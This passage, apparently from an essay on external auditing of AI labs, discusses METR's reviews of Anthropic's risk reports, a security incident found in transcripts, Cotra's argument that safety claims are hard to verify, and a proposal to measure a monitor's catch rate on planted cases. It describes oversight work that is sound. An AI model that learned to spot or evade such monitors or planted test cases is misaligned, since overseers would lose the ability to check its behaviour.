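The point about authority is right, and Second Sight's experience supports it. METR's published criticism of Anthropic makes the charge that it is too close to the company less convincing. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one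 of the company's own early warning thresholds. Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's staff came across the transcripts containing the fourth security incident while gathering material to send to METR.

More basically, there may be little to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. When a reviewer concludes that the risk is low, readers have to trust the reviewer's judgment instead of the company's. A monitor's catch rate on an agreed set of planted cases would be easier to check, because another team could run the same test and compare results.
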